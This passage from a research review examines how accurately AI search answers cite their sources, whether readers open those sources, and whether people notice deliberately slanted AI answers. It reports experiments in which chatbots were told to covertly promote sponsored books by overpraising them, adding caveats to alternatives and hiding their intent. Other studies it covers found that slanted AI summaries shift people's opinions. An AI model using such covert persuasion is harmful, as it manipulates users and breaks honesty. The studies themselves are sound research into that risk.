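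In the largest audit, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They examined 761,495 citations, and 30.6% distorted the source. The rate ranged from 12.3% for the best model to 44.9% for the worst. Most citations were either fully supported by the page or had no basis in it, with few in between.

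Seo and colleagues also judged whether each source was suitable for the question. A personal blog, for example, might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They judged 27.1% of citations unsuitable, and the models that did better at choosing suitable sources tended to do worse at reporting them accurately. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable type of source only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations distorted the page. A Claude Haiku model distorted the page in only 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable.

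A single small model, GPT-4o-mini, made all the judgments behind these results, although they agreed well with human annotators' judgments. The researchers could retrieve the source for only 63% of the citations. Forums blocked their software most often, so the results are weaker evidence about citations of forum posts.

### News

In a study the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in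 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

The 45% is a share of whole answers, so it is comparable to the 58% of AI Overviews with at least one unsupported claim, not to the 11% figure for individual claims. The comparison with the 58% is still rough, because the journalists counted only problems they considered significant but also marked answers down for missing context or for confusing opinion with fact. Broadcasters also compete with AI companies for audiences, so they have a stake in the results.

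The full EBU and BBC report describes improvements since a BBC study in February 2025, though it warns against comparing the results from all the broadcasters directly with that study. The EBU hoped to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures. AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the current rate may be quite different.

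Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a narrower test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). Futurism reports error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

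This 60% is how often the tools failed to identify where a passage came from, which most users never ask them to do. People often cite it as an error rate for AI search in general, but a tool could fail at this task and still summarise an article correctly once it had found it. The test is better evidence of how the tools behaved when they failed. They seldom declined to answer, and some invented links, which readers can at least detect by clicking on them.

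### Why the rates differ so much

| Audit | What the researchers counted | What they compared it with | Share without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Single claims in AI Overviews | All pages the Overview cited | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in medical Overviews | Pages cited for that statement | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Claims citing one video | Transcript, title and description | 3.7% to 18.7% |
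| Goyal and colleagues | Single claims in Reddit Answers | Comments from the retrieved threads | 11.0% or 28.8% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations by ten models | The cited page | 30.6% |

The measured error rate depends on whether an audit checks single claims or whole sentences. Suppose each claim has an 89% chance of being supported, as in the audit of Overviews, and each sentence contains three claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that the sources support all three is 0.89³, or about 70%. For the same answers, 11% of claims would then lack support, but about 30% of sentences would lack full support.

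In the Reddit audit, which claims counted as unsupported depended heavily on the checker. MiniCheck, a model designed to test whether a text supports a claim, and GPT-4o-mini, instructed to do the same job, checked the same 2,000 claims against the same comments. Both flagged 8.7% of the claims as unsupported, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Their agreement was moderate on comments that the answer quoted (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but close to chance on comments that the system had retrieved but not shown (0.09).

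An imperfect checker tends to overcount rare errors, because most of the claims it checks are supported and it can wrongly flag them. MiniCheck scored 77.4% on a standard test, averaging its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. If it is right 77.4% of the time on each kind, and 11% of the Reddit claims lack support, it would correctly flag 8.5% of all claims (77.4% of 11%) and wrongly flag another 20.1% (22.6% of the remaining 89%). The total would be 28.6%, close to the 28.8% that MiniCheck actually flagged.

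The two checkers may therefore have measured the same underlying rate of about 11%. But this depends on how accurate MiniCheck is on Reddit comments, which nobody has measured. A gap between the checkers would also appear if GPT-4o-mini had missed many real errors. Goyal and colleagues conclude that they can't determine the true rate from their data. They trust the comparison between subjects more, since both checkers found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance.

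Checkers also differ in what they count as support. In the video audit, GPT-5.2 flagged two to three times as many claims as the other two judges, and classified at least 60% of those as overstated. On the general-knowledge questions, it flagged 18.7% of the claims, but only about 7% if the overstated ones are excluded, which is close to the other judges' highest figures of 6.0% and 6.5%. The judges largely agreed on how often the system had made something up, but differed on how far a claim can go beyond its source and still be a fair summary, which people also disagree about.

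### Evidence that AI summaries are mostly accurate

Summarising one article that is already open should be easier than searching the web and combining several sources. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested this with 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. They opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and used each browser's own summary feature, producing 41,331 summaries.

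On average, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome did worst, with 76.6%. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's political leaning.

These figures are no better than those for AI Overviews, where 11.0% of claims lacked support, yet one paper treats its result as reassuring and the other as a concern, mostly because the errors differed in severity. Xia and colleagues read 90 of the summaries closely and found that most errors were imprecise wording or extra background that tended to be true. They estimate that fewer than 1% of all sentences contained an invented claim that the article didn't imply. The percentage of unsupported claims doesn't measure severity, since it counts an unsupported sentence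 about a drug's side effects, which is far likelier to hurt someone, the same as one about a minister's previous job.

This is good evidence that AI summaries are not full of invented claims. It applies when a reader has an English-language article about American politics open and asks for a summary of it. That reader can also check the summary unusually easily, because the source is on the same screen.

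### Is it distortion to soften a source's tone?

The summaries were also more neutral than the articles. Of the angry articles, 56.1% got a less angry summary, while 2.3% of articles without anger got an angry one. About 30% of articles with a left or right bias got a less biased summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one. Clickbait almost disappeared from the summaries. Xia and colleagues mostly treat these changes as improvements, and many readers would agree.

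Whether softening counts as distortion depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a columnist writes that a minister's "disgraceful" decision will close three hospitals, and the summary leaves out "disgraceful". A reader who wants to know about the hospitals loses nothing and may be better off, but one who wants to know what the columnist thinks gets the wrong impression, because the summary reads like a neutral report and omits the judgement that makes up much of an opinion piece. Xia and colleagues point out that a journalist's emotional language may also convey how urgent an event is, and may make the journalist's own bias easier to see.

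Softening is more serious when it affects one side more than the other, because it could amount to slant even if nobody intended it. All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. The summary was more neutral than the article for 41.2% of 835 favourable articles and 22.6% of 4,203 critical ones. For Democrats, the rates were almost equal, at 34.9% for favourable articles and 33.3% for critical ones.

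These rates change the overall balance of what people read. There were about five critical articles about Republicans for every favourable one. In the summaries, that ratio would rise to 6.6, leaving aside the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side. The ratio for Democrats would barely change, from 2.8 to 2.9. So each summary may be less partisan than its article while the whole collection becomes more lopsided. Xia and colleagues think the cause may be how the articles express praise and criticism, since a factual report of a scandal stays critical however calmly someone summarises it. This seems plausible, but readers would get the same picture whatever the cause, and they couldn't see the pattern in a single summary.

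### What sentence-by-sentence checks miss

All these checks start from the sentences in the answer, so they miss what the answer leaves out. An answer that gave only the first sentence of the insomnia page, with a link to it, would score 100% for both recall and precision.

The medical audit suggests how large this gap may be. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost, and stated errors for only 11%. However, the physicians listed what a good answer needs, which may differ from what the cited pages contain. If a page never mentioned a warning sign, an Overview that left it out would lose points without misreporting its source. To measure omissions against the sources, someone would have to decide which parts of each page matter, which is slower and more open to dispute than checking whether a sentence appears on the page.

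People can judge an answer as a whole more easily than a program that splits it into claims can. For example, the EBU's journalists rated whether answers gave enough context. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get their facts right but fail on context and judgement, which can make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

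Overgeneralisation, which means extending a finding beyond the people, conditions or period that the source covers, is a smaller change that checkers often let through. For instance, an answer might turn the insomnia trial into "This tablet helps people with insomnia fall asleep sooner." The trial lasted eight weeks and included only people aged 65 or under with mild insomnia, but an 80-year-old with severe insomnia could easily believe that the sentence applied to them. A lenient checker would accept the sentence because the page does report that people fell asleep sooner, while a strict one would mark it as overstated, as GPT-5.2 did with many of the claims about videos.

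Reddit Answers often makes a similar change by turning one person's experience into general advice. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments it quoted but 0.06% of the answers it wrote. Someone's comment that "magnesium worked for me" might become "Magnesium can help." The new sentence is true but incomplete. A checker would probably accept it, but the reader can no longer tell that the evidence is one stranger's experience.

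The system also favoured formal comments over personal ones, and popular comments over unpopular ones. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of those in the threads but only 0.53% of those it selected. An answer can therefore report every selected comment correctly and still make a divided community look as if it agreed. The checks establish only that the answer matches the cited page, so they also miss cases where the page itself is wrong or was written by an AI system.

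## Do readers of AI answers still open the sources?

Most readers of AI answers don't open the sources. When Google puts an AI Overview above its search results, people visit fewer websites than they otherwise would, and they seldom click the links in the Overview. Readers of a newspaper that added AI answers to its search opened the cited articles more often. Links seem to make people trust an answer more, even when the links are useless.

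### Clicks on Google's results pages

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, using tracking software they had installed for the Pew Research Center. The participants visited Google results pages 91,121 times. They clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview, but in only 8% of visits to pages with one. In 1% of visits to pages with an Overview, they clicked on a source it cited. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

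The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview. But most people probably didn't look beyond those three, since they had to click a button to see more.

These figures don't prove that Overviews cause people to click less. Google decides which searches get an Overview and, according to Xu and colleagues, doesn't publish its criteria. Someone who types the name of their bank wants the bank's website and will click through to it whatever else is on the page, while someone who asks how many ounces there are in a pound may not need a website at all. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran more than 11,000 searches and found that Google gave an AI answer to 49% of questions but to only 4% of searches for a particular site. Chapekis and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for the length and wording of the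 search and for each person's habits, but these controls don't measure how easily one sentence can answer a question. Chapekis and colleagues also had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced an Overview, so they probably misclassified some of the pages people saw in March.

A better test randomly assigns who sees the Overviews. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

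| | Normal Google | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| *Searches that trigger an Overview* | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| *Searches that don't trigger one* | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

The two groups behaved much the same on searches that don't trigger an Overview, where the extension changed nothing. This is strong evidence that the Overviews caused the difference on the other searches. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen reported a 39.8% fall in clicks.

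The experiment also makes the doubt about the Pew data less serious. When the extension hid the Overviews, people clicked nearly as often after searches that would have had one (0.61) as after other searches (0.66). On normal Google, the difference was much larger (0.38 and 0.63). Differences between the searches therefore explain only a small part of the gap on normal Google.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 28% of searches with an Overview led to at least one click on an outside website, far more than in the Pew data. Pew counted only the next page a person visited after each view of the results, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click that followed a search and excluded people who didn't browse much. The relative fall in clicks is probably more reliable than either study's absolute figures.

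Overviews reduced clicks when they appeared at the top of the page, as more than 80% of them did. People made 0.32 clicks per search with these Overviews and 0.60 without them. Hiding Overviews that appeared further down made no difference to clicks. But Google chooses the position, so the searches with lower Overviews may have differed in other ways.

People who could see Overviews visited fewer sources than people whose Overviews were hidden, but both groups rated Google just as highly for satisfaction, ease of use and quality of information. These ratings don't show whether either group was better informed, because someone who believes a false answer can still be satisfied with it.

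The remaining 295 people had to use AI Mode, in which Google replaces the list of results with a chatbot. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using normal Google for all their searches. Many dropped out or found ways around the extension, and those who stayed rated the experience about a point lower on a five-point scale. The people who stayed probably liked chatbots more than most, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

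*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a smaller effect on Wikipedia. It compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, before and after Google introduced Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the other versions. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers account for the whole fall, their visits dropped by 12% to 14%. Google also showed Overviews for only some searches at the time.

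In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about half of all Google searches without a visible AI Overview ended without a click. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a website, but AI can't be responsible for all of those.

People who click on a link aren't necessarily checking the answer, either. Someone who reads an Overview about insomnia tablets and then clicks on a result may want to buy some. Links inside Overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen, and some of the people who followed them must have wanted more detail rather than confirmation. The share of readers who open a source to check an answer must therefore be lower than the share who click.

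### When a newspaper runs the search

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website in October and November 2024. It involved 37,561 readers who used the site's search box. The newspaper randomly chose 10,922 of them to see an AI answer, with links to up to five Post articles, above the usual search results. The rest saw only the usual results.

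Readers who got AI answers read 18% less from articles per search, but they searched 29% more often. Each of them therefore read roughly 6% more from articles overall (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06).

After 14% of their searches, these readers went straight to an article that an AI answer had cited. That is far higher than the 1% in the Pew data, but the figures aren't strictly comparable. Lee and colleagues counted any article that an answer had cited during the visit, so some readers may have opened it from the ordinary results below. The share of searches followed by a click on any other result was 21 percentage points lower than in the group without AI answers, so the share leading straight to any article was about 7 points lower overall.

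The differences between a newspaper's website and Google probably explain much of this. People who search a newspaper's site have already chosen to read that newspaper, and many may be subscribers. Every link leads to another article on the same site, so readers don't have to wonder whether an unfamiliar website is any good or will ask for payment. Extra searches also help the newspaper because they can only lead to its own articles. Lee and colleagues point out that on a service such as Google, people may search more without reading more of what publishers write.

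Readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information, but the researchers counted an answer as consumed once it appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. The answers account for most of the increase. For example, 35.1% of readers with AI answers opened at least one article on a widely read topic, slightly fewer than the 36.9% of readers without them. Counting answers as well as articles raises the 35.1% to 55.4%.

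### Summaries in place of abstracts

Starting in December 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, briefly showed an AI summary by default on the page for each paper in its Digital Library. Readers had to select another tab to see the abstract, the short summary by the paper's own authors. Nelson (2026), who sits on the Digital Library's board, describes the change in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*

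The ACM's site displaces the abstract by design. People who skip the links under an AI Overview have chosen not to click, but a visitor to the ACM's site could get the AI's text without wanting it. An abstract is also a summary and can mislead, but its authors know the paper and put their names to it.

Authors complained on social media, and the ACM soon went back to showing their abstracts first. It now labels the AI summaries and shows when the system produced them. Nelson says nobody had told the board about the change, and he thinks it may have been a mistake by a staff member or contractor.

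The people who objected were mostly authors looking at summaries of their own work. Nelson notes that a summary may contain an error so subtle that only the author would detect it. He compares this with what the novelist Michael Crichton called the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, in which people see how badly a newspaper covers their own subject and then trust it on everything else. Nelson admits that his evidence is anecdotal. On another site, he looked at two AI summaries of a biology paper and found them easier to follow than the abstract, but he could only guess whether they were good because he knew nothing about the subject.

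### Links that reassure people who don't open them

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links make an answer seem more trustworthy. The researchers invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject, and to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, others with one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the links came from a Google search for the text of the answer. For the rest, the system randomly picked links from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about cooking.

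People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to display its web address, so even fewer can have read the page. Some answers had random citations, and people who checked those would have seen that the links were irrelevant. These checked answers scored 7.55 on average, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73). This comparison rests on few answers, but it makes sense that a useless link stops reassuring people once they see where it goes.

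People who checked the sources also trusted the answers less in general, but the study can't show whether doubt led them to check or checking led them to doubt.

Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults. Each person read search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable and complete they were. Adding reference links to an AI answer raised people's trust in it, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects (inflation, civilian oversight of the police and whether AI will replace jobs).

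Ding and colleagues found that invalid links lowered trust, but Li and Aral found that they made no difference. The results may differ because a link to a cooking site under an answer about the Moon looks wrong at a glance, whereas an invented reference can look plausible. If so, readers can catch irrelevant links fairly easily but have to open plausible ones to find out whether they are valid.

Li and Aral also found some evidence that readers are wary of AI. People trusted the same text slightly less when the researchers presented it as an AI answer rather than as ordinary search results. Links reassured people, but those who saw them also clicked more and spent longer on the answer than those who saw an AI answer without links. Links therefore prompt some people to check the sources, while making others feel that they don't need to.

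Readers who never open the links are reassured as much by a bad link as by a good one. A footnote is normally some evidence of honesty because an author who invents one risks being caught, but that risk depends on someone checking. An AI system can easily attach a link to every sentence, and audits have found that many cited pages don't support the sentences they accompany.

### What people say they do

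Surveys suggest that people check sources more often than the browsing data show. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of respondents who saw AI answers in search engines said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey for a British publishers' trade body in which only a quarter of ChatGPT users said they clicked on links. Publishers have an interest in showing that AI reduces their traffic, but even this figure is well above 1%.

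People probably overstate how often they check, because checking is the responsible thing to do. But part of the difference comes from counting people rather than answers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, although they checked fewer than 10% of the answers. Someone who checks one answer in ten might honestly say that they check sources.

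AI chatbots are still a minor way to get news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people in its international survey used them for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called them their main source. Use was highest among the youngest adults, at 17%.

Many more people come across AI answers without looking for them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a newer nine-country survey in which 57% of respondents had seen an AI answer in a search engine during the previous week. Among people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers.

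One result from the chatbot survey also shows how a summary can mislead while giving the right number. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of *all* respondents, the great majority of whom don't use chatbots for news, always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources. Among those who do use chatbots for news, the figure was 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. But The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reported that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news while "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". A reader would naturally take the 4% as a share of active users too, which makes them seem about ten times less likely to click through than they said they were. Readers couldn't detect the mistake from that sentence alone, but they could find it by opening the original.

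Chatbot users may also click for different reasons. They were less likely than people who get news from search engines to say they clicked for more detail (51% vs. 59%), and more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. These motives are self-reported, but they suggest that some readers do use links to check the news.

### Is it reasonable not to check?

A reader who doesn't click may already have what they came for. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Microsoft employees, calls this "good abandonment" and warns against treating every search without a click as a failure. If errors are rare and little depends on the answer, checking may waste time.

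How far this defence goes depends on the numbers. Suppose that a claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, that opening the source would reveal the error with probability *d*, that acting on the error would cost the reader *L*, and that checking costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose checking a claim takes half a minute and always reveals an error if there is one, so *d* is 1. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, the cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims. If 2.7% is also the chance that a claim is wrong, checking is worthwhile when the reader would lose more than 0.5 ÷ 0.027, or about 19 minutes, to an error. If all the claims without proper support (11%) were wrong, the threshold would fall to about four and a half minutes.

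By this calculation, nobody needs to check the year a film came out before mentioning it to a friend, but a person about to drive an hour to a shop should probably check its opening times. Checking every claim makes little sense, because an average Overview contains about 13 and checking them all would take six or seven minutes. Many people would find it quicker to ignore the Overview and read one good page.

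People's behaviour partly fits this reasoning. In Simon's survey, 64% said they used AI because it was faster and easier, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Many people seem to know that they are giving up some accuracy for convenience. The 2025 Reuters Institute survey found that people's trust was more conditional for subjects such as health and politics, where many said they verified the answers, which is sensible if they actually do it.

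But a reader has to estimate *p* with little evidence. Error rates vary a great deal between subjects and systems, and a wrong answer usually reads as well as a right one. Experience doesn't help much either, because someone who never checks will seldom discover an error and can be as confident after a hundred false answers as after a hundred true ones. The experiments with links are worrying because random or invented links can raise people's trust, which lowers their estimate of *p* although the answer is no more likely to be right.

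Readers can also find it hard to judge the stakes. If an answer about the herbal tablet for insomnia leaves out the trial's age limit, a 70-year-old reading it won't know to be careful. The audit of medical Overviews also showed that people can't safely assume errors are rare in answers about health.

The calculation also treats each answer separately. That works if the errors are accidental and point in different directions, because believing a few unrelated falsehoods about films and shops does little harm. But errors that share a direction can add up. Someone might reasonably decide that no single answer about a company's products is worth half a minute of checking, and after fifty such answers think much better of the company than the sources justify.

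## Do people notice when an AI answer is slanted on purpose?

People mostly don't notice when an AI answer is slanted on purpose. In the most detailed experiment so far, chatbots secretly promoted certain books, and fewer than a quarter of users reported any bias. Other experiments have found that slanted AI text changes people's opinions on health and politics, but most didn't measure whether anyone noticed the slant. Outside the laboratory, people have mainly caught slanted systems when the slant was crude or the question was about something they already knew.

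Slanting an AI system takes little work. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), researchers built fact-checking chatbots for each side of American politics. They limited each chatbot's searches to left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and instructed the model to express that side's principles. This setup affects both which sources the chatbot uses and how it presents them.

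### A chatbot with books to promote

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well a chatbot could steer people and whether people could tell. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. When someone told the chatbot what they liked, the system found the five closest matches and randomly marked one as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would choose the sponsored book about 20% of the time.

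The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without saying so. Another had a chatbot that also showed the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. The other three had a chatbot instructed to push people strongly towards the sponsored book.

These three persuading chatbots differed in how open they were about sponsorship. The basic one was told never to mention it, but there was no limit on how enthusiastic it could be. In the labelled version, people read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the hidden version, the chatbot had to persuade people without making them suspicious, for instance by keeping its descriptions of all the books about the same length.

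| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

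The way the chatbot described the books mattered, while switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The researchers used five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between them, so the effect is probably not specific to one company's product.

The basic persuading chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book to about 41 points above chance, while the version that hid its intent raised it to about 21 points above chance. A company that wants to avoid suspicion may therefore have to accept less influence. But the version that hid its intent still worked much better than putting the sponsored book first, and the share of people who reported bias was not significantly higher than with the neutral chatbot.

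### What counted as detection

After choosing a book, each person said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of every book the shop had recommended to them and picked the ones it had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of their picks that were sponsored, so someone who picked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Those who said no scored zero. Detection accuracy is the average of everyone's scores.

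Salvi and colleagues separated noticing bias from identifying the promoted books. With the basic persuading chatbot, only 22.3% of people reported bias, but 80.1% of those people's picks were correct. Multiplying the two figures gives the 17.9% in the table. The average is low because most people noticed nothing, though the few who did usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting.

People who reported bias on the search page picked correctly only 24.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. This suggests that roughly one person in ten will report bias when asked, even if the text has no noticeable bias. Asking about bias also put the idea in people's heads, so even fewer might have mentioned it unprompted.

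However, the score probably misses some people who noticed the promotion but didn't think of it as bias. In the labelled version, about 60% said they had noticed no bias, despite the warning and the labels. They can't all have overlooked the word "Sponsored". Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. Something similar may have happened without labels. People who ask for a recommendation expect the chatbot to prefer one book, so they may take its enthusiasm as a sign of a good match.

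Deliberate slant is harder to recognise in advice than in a report. A reader may wonder why a summary of a trial is full of praise for an insomnia tablet. The same enthusiasm seems normal when a chatbot recommends a novel after asking what the reader enjoys.

### Underselling the other four books

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers looked for eleven techniques in the book descriptions. Three AI models checked each description, and a technique counted only if all three found it.

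The chatbots almost always praised the sponsored book more than its catalogue description justified. Such exaggeration was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. The chatbots were also much more likely to connect the sponsored book to the person's tastes (a 65-point gap). Outright false praise was rare, with a gap of only 3 points.

They also made the unsponsored books less appealing. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common in descriptions of these books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. To take an invented example, a chatbot asked for a funny novel might write a warm paragraph about how well the sponsored book suits the reader, then describe another as "a light comedy, though the pace can be slow", without saying anything false.

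People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot added more caveats to the other books, and next most likely when it described the others more flatly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on diminishing the alternatives than on promoting the sponsored book. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the chatbots praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, leaving hardly any conversations without praise for comparison. The chatbots also chose their own techniques, and may have used more caveats with people who were already easier to steer.

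The hidden version mostly dropped the flat descriptions, and the gap fell from 42 points to 8. It kept more of the caveats, so that gap fell only from 55 points to 38. This makes sense because a short, dull description looks odd next to a long, warm one, while a caveat can make an adviser seem honest.

A reader would have to compare the chatbot's descriptions of all five books to catch this, because some of the slant was in what it wrote, or left out, about the books other than the chosen one. The participants at least had all five descriptions in front of them, but an AI answer that recommends a single product gives its reader nothing to compare.

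### Changed opinions about health and politics

Being influenced by slanted text is different from noticing the slant. Someone who reads a one-sided summary of a medicine's risks may become more wary of the medicine even though they know the summary is one-sided, while another reader may miss the slant and still not be persuaded. The book experiment measured both influence and detection, but most experiments on health and politics provide evidence mainly about influence.

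Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about four disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary shifted their attitudes towards it by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with people who saw none, a modest effect. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle. Summaries that emphasised benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI more.

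These results don't show that the readers were fooled. Someone who learns about a real harm and becomes more cautious has responded sensibly. Comparing a one-sided summary with no summary can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of the information.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, made a better comparison by giving everyone a summary of the same events. Their 1,912 participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. All were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored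 these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 |

The shifts are small, but they came from reading two short texts. The default version moved people about half as far as the deliberately liberal one, although nobody had asked for a slant. A reader who noticed that a summary leaned one way couldn't tell whether someone had asked for it to. The experiment shows only that GPT-4o's default framing was more liberal than Wikipedia's, not that Wikipedia is neutral.

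The conservative version mainly shifted the opinions of people who were already conservative, while the liberal version shifted those of readers of all political views. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model may have written less persuasively when the instruction went against its usual framing. They measured opinions but not detection, so we can't tell from their results whether liberals resisted the conservative text because they recognised its slant.

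Conversations with a slanted chatbot can also change people's political opinions. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with chatbots that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. On topics that conservatives usually favour, a liberal chatbot reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans, and a conservative chatbot increased support among Democrats. The results were the same among participants with no previous knowledge of the topic.

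People may not realise how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. They reversed the judgements in Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews, so that "easy to use" might become "difficult to use". Participants rated each product before and after reading the summary, and before and after reading four real reviews. On average, reading the summary moved their attitude 0.64 points towards its judgement on a five-point scale.

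Participants also ranked the summary, the reviews and the product description by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had influenced them more. The reverse was true in only about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. That is plausible, but participants were ranking helpfulness, and a person can find something unhelpful and still know that it influenced them.

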